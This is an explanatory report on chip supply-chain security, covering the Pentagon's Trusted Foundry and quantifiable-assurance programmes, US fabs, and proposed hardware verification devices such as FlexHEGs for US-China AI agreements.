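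Chip supply can be disrupted without a war. GAO, the agency that audits the American government for Congress, notes that a worldwide chip shortage lasted from 2020 to 2023 and exposed how few regions make chips. In September 2025, Taiwan put pressure on South Africa, which wanted to downgrade Taiwan's representative office, by requiring advance approval for most chip sales to the country. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Curbs Chip Exports to South Africa in Rare Power Move* (2025) called this the first time Taiwan had used its chip industry as a weapon against a country closely allied with China. Taiwan suspended the measure within days to allow talks.

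Taiwan is very unlikely to do the same to the United States, which supplies most of its weapons. The bigger danger for American buyers is that China could force Taiwan to stop exporting, or make exporting impossible.

### The Trusted Foundry programme

The Pentagon worried about foreign foundries long before AI accelerators became important. In 2004 it and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry programme by contracting with IBM, which then had leading-edge fabs in New York and Vermont, to make chips for sensitive military and intelligence systems. The Pentagon later extended the programme to other companies that design, package or test chips.

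According to Chesebrough (2023), a trusted source must provide a documented chain of custody, a supply with no serious threat of disruption, and protection against tampering and reverse engineering. In principle, these requirements cover sabotage, leakage and loss of supply.

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits each supplier for particular services after examining how it handles designs, wafers and staff access, and reviews the accreditation every year. At an accredited fab, employees with security clearances oversee the handling of masks and wafers for classified chips. A separate contracting office gives military programmes access to the fabs and lets several programmes share one wafer, which makes small orders cheaper. An archived page of the Trusted Foundry Program listed 49 accredited suppliers.

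Pentagon rules required important military systems to use accredited suppliers for chips made specially for those systems. The rules did not cover ordinary commercial chips, which make up most of the chips in military equipment.

### Why the accredited fabs fell behind

A leading-edge fab costs tens of billions of dollars and has to sell huge numbers of chips to recover the money. The Pentagon buys only about 1% of the world's chips, too few to keep such a fab in business. IBM's fabs were losing money, and in 2014 it agreed to hand them to GlobalFoundries, a US-based foundry owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take them, according to Coleman (2023), *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*. Victoria Coleman was then the US Air Force's chief scientist, and the review gives the views of a panel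 of 27 experts.

The sale left the Pentagon's main source of trusted chips with a foreign owner. GlobalFoundries then stopped developing its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and no longer competed to make the most advanced chips. Its fab in Malta, New York, was accredited for 12-nanometre chips in 2023, about five years after that process entered production. DMEA's director, quoted in Silicon Semiconductor, said this was the most advanced process for custom chips at any accredited supplier. Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit a newer one.

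The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) gives two reasons why modern fabs stayed out of the trusted-foundry programme. First, they need specialists from all over the world, which is hard to reconcile with rules restricting who may see military designs. Second, the rules did not reflect a change in chip design that lets engineers load a chip's secret functions after it leaves the fab.

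A new military GPS receiver needed a more advanced process than any accredited fab offered. Officials refused to exempt it from the rule, so the programme's managers proposed other safeguards. The foundry would make a chip without the specifically military functions, and the programme would add those later. Like split manufacturing, this hides part of the design from the foundry. The approvals took more than two years.

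In May 2020 a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the trusted foundry model had failed. The Pentagon would instead assume "that nothing the DoD buys is safe" and check everything before using it.

### Evidence instead of clearances

The Pentagon called the new approach quantifiable assurance. Coleman's panel put the difference simply: Trusted Foundry relies on trusting people, and quantifiable assurance relies on trusting data. A commercial fab already measures its wafers constantly to find defects, and independent reviewers would search those measurements for signs of tampering. The evidence would include:

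- results of checks on the design and on any circuit blocks bought from other companies;
- layout methods that make it harder to insert a hardware Trojan or easier to find one;
- the time each batch of wafers spent at every step, since an unexplained delay might have given someone a chance to tamper with it;
- process measurements that would show whether the fab had treated one customer's batch differently;
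- production counts that might reveal unauthorised extra chips.

A fab could collect this evidence without employing only cleared Americans. However, most of it would come from the company under suspicion. Dishonest managers at a foundry could falsify the data, just as a packager can sign a false record. If someone had altered the layout file beforehand, even accurate measurements would show a normal batch, because the fab would have made what the file specified. The method works best against a few dishonest employees who cannot control all of a fab's data.

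The Pentagon tested the method on three military chips: a processor for spacecraft, a radio-signal chip with both analog and digital circuits, and a digital transceiver. Intel made two of them on its 16-nanometre process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12-nanometre process. The pilot applied only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance and didn't cover packaging.

Both foundries delivered the data the Pentagon requested. Companies already collected nearly everything the lowest level required, with the notable exception of country of origin. Reviewers found inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data. But companies reported the data by hand in different formats, and reviewers had far more of it than they could easily compare. Licences for bought-in designs allowed companies to share them only with named individuals, and some makers of design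 software required confidentiality agreements before anyone could see its output.

### Whether auditors found that it works

No auditor has found that quantifiable assurance reliably catches tampering. The Inspector General looked only at whether the Pentagon was ready to adopt it, and explicitly did not judge whether either approach works. The Pentagon had missed a January 2021 legal deadline for setting new security standards. The NSA was supposed to help lead the work and analyse threats, but it declined because it could not expand its capacity in time.

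Coleman's panel considered the method promising but still a prototype. It rejected the name because assurance "cannot be measured or quantified," although experts can weigh the evidence. In an academic project with the same name, Ahmed and colleagues tried to estimate a chip's security before manufacture. They explain that this is difficult partly because a circuit block can become more or less secure once engineers connect it to the rest of the chip. Improving protection against one attack can also weaken protection against another.

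Pentagon officials argued in 2022 that they could not plan a full transition until someone had proved that the new method protected chips at least as well as Trusted Foundry. A congressional committee feared that this was an "insurmountable hurdle," since it is very hard to prove that any security system works. Trusted Foundry had not passed such a test either. Coleman's panel noted that one can reasonably assume, but not prove, that cleared staff have not tampered with production. In its view, Trusted Foundry mainly prevents leaks and relies on the assumption that normal commercial practice will prevent tampering. The panel recommended using both approaches for the most sensitive chips.

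Trusted Foundry rules covered custom military chips, and the Pentagon was developing quantifiable assurance for those chips and for FPGAs. Neither approach did much for AI accelerators, because the GPUs that the Pentagon buys from Nvidia are ordinary commercial products, which neither covered.

### TSMC in Arizona

The American government has tried to reduce the risk of losing supply mainly by paying companies to build fabs in the United States. Congress provided $39 billion for chip factories in 2022, but officials did not make the first award until September 2024, according to GAO. TSMC won $6.6 billion for its site in Phoenix. It has since raised its planned investment there to $165 billion, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre.

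TSMC's first Arizona fab began making 4-nanometre chips in late 2024, and in October 2025 Nvidia announced the site's first wafer of Blackwell dies. The dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging then. As of late 2025, Amkor expected to start production at its new Arizona packaging plant in early 2028, and TSMC was also planning its own packaging in the state.

Rubin needs a newer process than the first fab offers. In early 2026 TSMC expected its second Arizona fab, which will use the 3-nanometre process, to start production in 2027. TSMC develops its new processes in Taiwan and introduces them there first, so a blockade of Taiwan would cut off the newest accelerators even if the Arizona fabs were running at full speed. It would also separate those fabs from many of the engineers who solve their problems.

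### The January 2026 trade deal

On 15 January 2026 the American and Taiwanese governments announced a trade deal meant to move more production to the United States. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in American chip, AI and energy production, including money TSMC had already promised. The Taiwanese government would guarantee up to $250 billion in credit for further investment. The United States agreed to lower its general tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%.

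The deal also ties relief from chip tariffs to new American factories. While a company is building a fab in the United States, it can import up to 2.5 times that fab's planned capacity without paying the special chip tariff. After the fab opens, the limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity. A company whose American fab made 20,000 wafers a month could then import the equivalent of another 30,000, so up to 60% of its tariff-free supply could still come from abroad.

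The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said he wanted to bring 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called that impossible. Yih (2026), in *The Case Against the Proposed Chip Security Act in Taiwan*, reports that Taiwan's main opposition party planned a law to tighten oversight of chip companies' foreign investments. The proposal shares its name with the American bill on location checks but is unrelated to it. Yih objects that the law would involve lawmakers directly in private investment decisions.

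Many Taiwanese regard TSMC's importance as a reason for other countries to defend Taiwan. This gives them a security interest in keeping the newest fabs there, which conflicts with the United States' security interest in moving them elsewhere.

### Intel and the Secure Enclave

Intel is the only American-owned company with leading-edge processes for making processors. In September 2024 the government awarded it up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make advanced chips in the United States for the military and intelligence agencies. Unlike GlobalFoundries' accredited fab, Intel's newest fab in Arizona uses a process, 18A, that competes with TSMC's 2-nanometre technology.

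Eleven months later, the Trump administration exchanged this award and Intel's other unpaid chip subsidies for shares. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company, including $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave. Intel still had to carry out the programme. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

Owning shares in Intel does not help the government determine whether a particular chip contains a Trojan. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the government profits if Intel wins defence orders, while Pentagon officials must decide whether Intel's chips are secure enough to buy. The investment does help keep an American alternative to TSMC in business, which IBM's contract failed to do.

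### Is a domestic fab a trustworthy one?

Making chips in the United States doesn't remove the risk from insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, who had worked as an engineer for Google in California, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres to benefit China. A fab in Arizona can require security clearances for military work, but it would struggle to find enough specialists if it required them for every employee.

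American fabs also rely on foreign machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. If it can do the same in Arizona, a foreign company could remotely disable a leading American fab. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Intel had tested tools from ACM Research, a Californian company whose units in Shanghai and South Korea were under American sanctions. Intel said it did not use ACM's tools in production.

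Two accidents at TSMC show how faulty tools and materials can disrupt production. In 2018 a new machine brought a computer virus into TSMC's network and halted production at several fabs. In 2019 a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical used to print patterns, ruined thousands of wafers and cut the company's quarterly revenue by about $550 million. TSMC soon noticed both problems. A saboteur could use the same routes to stop production, but adding a working hardware Trojan this way would be much harder, because a chemical affects the whole wafer and cannot rewire a chosen circuit.

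Packaging is a more serious gap. Coleman's panel rated the risks to custom military chips at each stage, given the safeguards available in 2023.

| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the military programme |
| Checking the design | Medium to high | Depends on the military programme |
| Making masks | Medium to low | Low |
| Making wafers | Medium to low | Low |
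| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Loading settings and software | High | Depends on the military programme |

Wafer production is one of the least risky stages by these ratings, so the panel advised against prioritising extra security in mask and wafer production. Moving only wafer production to Arizona secures that stage, but the dies might still go to Taiwan for packaging, where they would be joined to Korean memory. Packagers can't add a Trojan circuit to a finished die, but they can swap the die or add another component.

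The panel may have underestimated the risk of tampering at the fab. It thought that changing a chip there undetected would be extremely difficult, but Yang and colleagues built a working attack whose trigger needed only one added gate. The panel's ratings also leave out the risk of losing supply, which is the strongest argument for building fabs in Arizona.

The American government has more legal power over a domestic fab than over one in Taiwan. It can search the site, question employees, demand records and prosecute anyone who tampers with a chip, without asking Taiwan for help. A Chinese buyer would see the same power as a danger, because a government that can enter a fab to look for Trojans might also order someone there to insert one.

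## Chips that rival states could both trust

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, for example by capping the computing used to train any one model, each would want to check that the other complied. That would require a measuring device inside the other country's data centres, and each country would have reason to doubt a device the other had built. The host would worry that it leaked secrets or could shut the machines down, and the inspectors would worry that the host had rigged it to give false readings.

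### A 1970s processor for inspecting warheads

Nuclear inspectors have needed electronics that rival states can both trust for decades. A warhead's gamma rays can confirm that it is genuine, but a detailed measurement would also reveal how it is built. Engineers have therefore designed "information barriers," which process the measurement internally and display only a pass or a fail. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reported that thirty years of research had produced no barrier acceptable to both sides, because they could not both trust the electronics.

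One proposal is to build an inspection device around a processor from the 1970s. The chip's makers could hardly have planted a backdoor to defeat a device that nobody had yet designed, and the chip has so little computing power that a cheat would struggle to hide extra software on it.

The prototype uses an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its MOS 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have reconstructed the whole circuit from photographs. Two new circuit boards connect the computer to a standard radiation detector.

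1. Inspectors measure a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, and the computer stores the result as a template.
2. For each further warhead, the detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes.
3. The computer sorts them by energy into 12 groups. For each group it takes the difference between the count and the template's count, squares it and divides by the template's count, then adds up the 12 results.
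4. The warhead passes if the total is below a limit that the two sides have agreed.

Kütt and Glaser tested the device on weak radioactive sources, not real warheads. They made 150 measurements of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with caesium added, and the totals clearly separated the two.

The prototype includes new boards that a saboteur could target, although their designs are public. Factories still make the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm that a particular chip was old or unaltered. The researchers planned to examine X-ray microscopy as a way to do this.

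The idea works for warheads because the calculation is tiny. Nvidia's H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A 6502 running at 1 megahertz can add at most about 500,000 pairs of 8-bit numbers a second, so it would need about 125 years to repeat one second of the H100's work. Even spot checks would be too slow. One round of Freivalds' test on an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix product takes about 200 million multiplications. At 100 clock cycles each, the 6502 would need more than five hours to check a result that an H200 produces in about a millisecond. Any chip fast enough for modern AI was made when governments already had reasons to tamper with it.

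### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a new device instead. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, commissioned the work. The device, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, consists of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor is a small chip between the accelerator and the outside world that monitors the data and instructions passing in and out. The enclosure surrounds both chips. If its sensors detect tampering, they erase the secret keys, and they could also be designed to disable the accelerator permanently.

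If a treaty capped the number of operations used to train a model, a country could show compliance without revealing the model.

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its accelerator contributes to an intermediate result.
2. When the accelerator sends that result to another one, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt with the count.
3. The next guarantee processor adds its own accelerator's operations, and this continues until training ends.
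4. The guarantee processors combine the receipts into a signed certificate that the total is below the cap, without giving the exact figure.

The receipts must record which accelerator performed each operation. If one accelerator does 2,000 operations and a second does 1,000 more and returns the result, the total is 3,000. A simple counter on the first accelerator might count its own 2,000 twice and report 5,000.

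Inspectors would also want to check that a country had not secretly trained a second model. To do this, they would need receipts for nearly all the computing a data centre could have done. A centre with 10,000 accelerators has 7.2 million accelerator-hours in a 30-day month. If receipts cover 7 million, the remaining 200,000 are too few for a forbidden training run that needs 1 million. But five such centres would together have 1 million unaccounted hours, enough for that run.

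The guarantee processor must also check that the accelerator is doing the declared work. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that the processor repeat a random sample of the accelerator's calculations. They would prefer a processor about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units in a Blackwell GPU.

A FlexHEG could enforce rules as well as verify compliance, by stopping the accelerator unless its owner installed an approved update every few months. Several countries could share control of this kill switch, but sharing is awkward with only two. If both must sign each update, either can stop the other's accelerators by refusing, and if one signature is enough, either can rewrite the rules alone. Petrie and Aarne consider a permanent fallback that would slow the accelerators instead of stopping them, but nobody could fix a security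 flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A device that only verifies compliance avoids this problem, and Petrie and colleagues think it may also make an agreement more stable.

### Three routes to a trusted design

Aarne and Petrie describe three ways rival countries could come to trust the same device. The quickest would probably be for experts from both countries to review an existing design, such as the open root of trust Caliptra. But reviewers can miss a subtle weakness. Many cryptographers suspect that the National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that became an American standard. Companies also design commercial security chips to resist attackers less powerful than governments, and they often cut testing short to release a product sooner.

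The two countries could instead design the device together from the start, so that an engineer who wanted to add a weakness would have to justify it to the other side. This would take longer, but Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be necessary for the enclosure, because physical security is a less established science than cryptography and engineers can seldom prove mathematically that a physical defense works.

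If the countries couldn't cooperate so closely, each bloc could make its own guarantee processor to the same specification. All data would pass through both processors, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor could not then produce a false certificate, because the Chinese processor's output would not match. Aarne and Petrie suggest that using two processors might raise the extra cost from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's cost, which they consider tolerable.

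However, either country could deliberately make its own processor disagree, which would lock the other's accelerators. Petrie and Aarne mention a majority vote among three processors, but this would help only if both countries trusted a third manufacturer. The circuit that compares the outputs also needs protection. They imagine one enclosure inside another, with each bloc making one of them.

### Joint oversight of production

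An approved design is no use if the fab makes a different chip. Aarne and Petrie propose that production be overseen by an international body, the participating states, or both.

1. Inspectors from each bloc stay in the fab, with cameras covering the work. Where possible, the machines make only the approved design unless the international body authorises a change.
2. The overseers assign finished guarantee processors at random to testing sites that the manufacturer does not run.
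3. Parts travel between sites in packaging that shows whether anyone has opened it.
4. Inspectors test a random sample of about one finished device in 1,000 and photograph some of the chips. The tests include setting off the self-disabling mechanism.
5. The overseers assign the remaining devices to customers at random.

Aarne and Petrie argue that a saboteur would have to defeat several of these layers at once, so even an imperfect version would probably make production harder to attack than the finished devices. This is plausible for a small chip. At the speed that Puschner and colleagues reached on their 28-nanometre chip, one microscope could photograph the cells of a 5-square-millimetre guarantee processor in about eight days. But checking more work requires a larger processor, which is harder to inspect. A processor with 1/192 of a Blackwell GPU's computing power would need roughly 8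 square millimetres even on Blackwell's own process, and far more on an older process that both countries could use.

Inspectors could also learn trade secrets from the production line. Several TSMC engineers went to prison for leaking details of its 2-nanometre process, and the company would be reluctant to let Chinese officials into its newest fabs. The countries could make a simple guarantee processor in an older fab, where there are fewer secrets to protect. They would still have to monitor the advanced fabs, though, because someone there could secretly make accelerators without the processor.

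### Doubts about the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne concede that governments can probably break into the best enclosures available, though they found it hard to estimate the cost per device. When they wrote, only four products held the highest rating under FIPS 140, an American standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, but researchers had broken an older IBM device.

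An accelerator is harder to enclose than a small security chip. A Blackwell GPU can give off 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or liquid to cool it might also let in an attacker's probe. Repairs would also require opening the enclosure, which inspectors would prefer nobody did. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about a 97.5% chance of at least one failure. Operators could seal in spare accelerators or enclose each one separately, but separate enclosures would take longer to design.

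If the device only verifies, the enclosure has to reveal a break-in but doesn't have to prevent it, and a country would struggle to open thousands of enclosures without inspectors noticing. Enforcing rules is harder, because the enclosure must disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the controls. Aarne and Petrie also note that compromising even one device might be enough to steal a powerful model.

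David Dalrymple, who originated the FlexHEG idea, first imagined a device that would enforce agreed rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. He and his co-authors now consider important parts of this infeasible, at least for early versions. The device would need nearly perfect security, and it cannot detect how people use a computation's results. For example, a search for software flaws may involve the same calculations whether the user wants to fix them or exploit them. Inspectors would still have to visit, and they would need a register of who owned each device to do so.

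### Checks that rely less on new chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to check existing accelerators from the outside. A network tap would record the data that accelerators exchange. Power meters and other sensors would help inspectors estimate how much computing a data centre had done. The host would declare what it had run, and inspectors would repeat some of that work on a separate cluster and compare the results.

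Both countries would have to trust the taps, the sensors and the separate cluster, but not the accelerators. The cluster could be small enough for them to guard together. The inspectors would have to allow for rounding differences between machines, and the host would have to let secret models and data into the cluster.

Measurements from outside can be ambiguous. Power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from power use, network traffic and other readings, but the data centre operators were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against operators who disguise their work.

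A physical limit on data links may be harder to evade. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of groups of 128 accelerators with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. A chatbot's answers are short enough to pass through a slow link, but accelerators training a large model together must repeatedly exchange large sets of corrections to it. For a model with a trillion parameters, one set of 16-bit corrections is 2 terabytes, which would take more than four hours to cross a 1-gigabit-per-second link. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. New training methods that exchange less data would make the limit less effective.

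Inspectors could also count accelerators and install cameras to check that none leave the building. Scher and Thiergart argue that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. But a government may find that access hard to grant, because inspectors could learn where its largest data centres are and how they work.

Baker and colleagues add three methods that rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary spying. These need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

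### How long it would take

Baker and colleagues conclude that until research makes substantial progress, countries will probably be able to get around devices built into chips or attached to them. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Published estimates vary mainly with how much new hardware each method needs.

| Method | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
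| Inspections of data centres | Could start immediately | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on exported chips that could also support a treaty | About a year | Avellar |
| One FlexHEG design for existing accelerators | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| FlexHEGs installed on existing accelerators | Two to four years, if they are easy to fit | Petrie and Aarne |
| FlexHEGs built into new accelerators | 3.7 to 7.9 years | Petrie and Aarne |
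| Operation counters built into accelerators | 1.5 to 4 years to develop, then about 4 to spread | Ansari |

The estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years is counted from when a manufacturer begins serious work. It allows one to four years to change the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new accelerators to displace the old ones in frontier AI. If a manufacturer had begun in December 2026, the new accelerators would have displaced the old ones between 2030 and 2034.

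The dates and costs given here are rough estimates by researchers, not commitments by the companies that would do the work. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, which was possible only at the most optimistic end of their own range. They thought an outside team could develop a working version for $10 million to $100 million, a small sum compared with the cost of a large AI data centre. But installing it would require help from chip designers or data-centre operators.

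### Existing chips and unequal positions

New devices cannot monitor accelerators that nobody has declared. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and finds that they focus more on monitoring known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden facilities to fail first as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips.

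The research group Epoch AI traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Epoch had identified the facilities that house only about 15% of the total, though it had looked only for large ones. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A country could therefore hide 50,000 accelerators by spreading them over ten ordinary-looking buildings.

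Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' records, after which owners would return some of the older accelerators to be fitted with FlexHEGs. They admit that a government could pressure companies to falsify records. China would also have to declare its smuggled accelerators, and it might refuse unless the United States promised not to punish the buyers.

Even an agreement that both countries could verify might not suit both. A cap that froze AI at its present level would preserve the American lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one. Such a threat works best while China depends on foreign technology, but that dependence is also why Chinese officials distrust American chips. If an American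 company made the first FlexHEGs, Chinese officials might see them as similar to the tracking and shutdown functions they accused Nvidia of hiding in the H20.

The American advantage may not last. Ansari warns that hardware checks are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period could end about when the checks are ready. If China made its own accelerators, it would be harder to pressure but could negotiate as more of an equal.

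In a simple mathematical model by Petrie and colleagues, an agreement was stable if cheating gave a country at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race and both countries saw at least a 10% risk of catastrophe without an agreement. Both also had to believe that winning was not vastly better than keeping the present balance of power, and a country that expects to win may disagree with its rival about that.

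### Prototypes and official interest by late 2026

Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. The prototype is much simpler than a guarantee processor that inspects all the data passing through. According to Petrie and colleagues, researchers have also used existing confidential computing to test a model without showing its parameters to the tester or the test questions to its developer. That experiment relied on commercial hardware, which a hostile government could probably defeat.

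The United States and China have discussed AI, but their publicly reported talks have not covered hardware that both could trust. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips and that Beijing had not yet said whether it would accept. In November Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. A guarantee processor would be of limited use here because it could not detect whether an officer had really considered a decision before approving it.

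Researchers have gone further than their governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western authors, discusses how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. It says that finding arrangements acceptable to both will take more research and testing, and the involvement of public authorities and industry.
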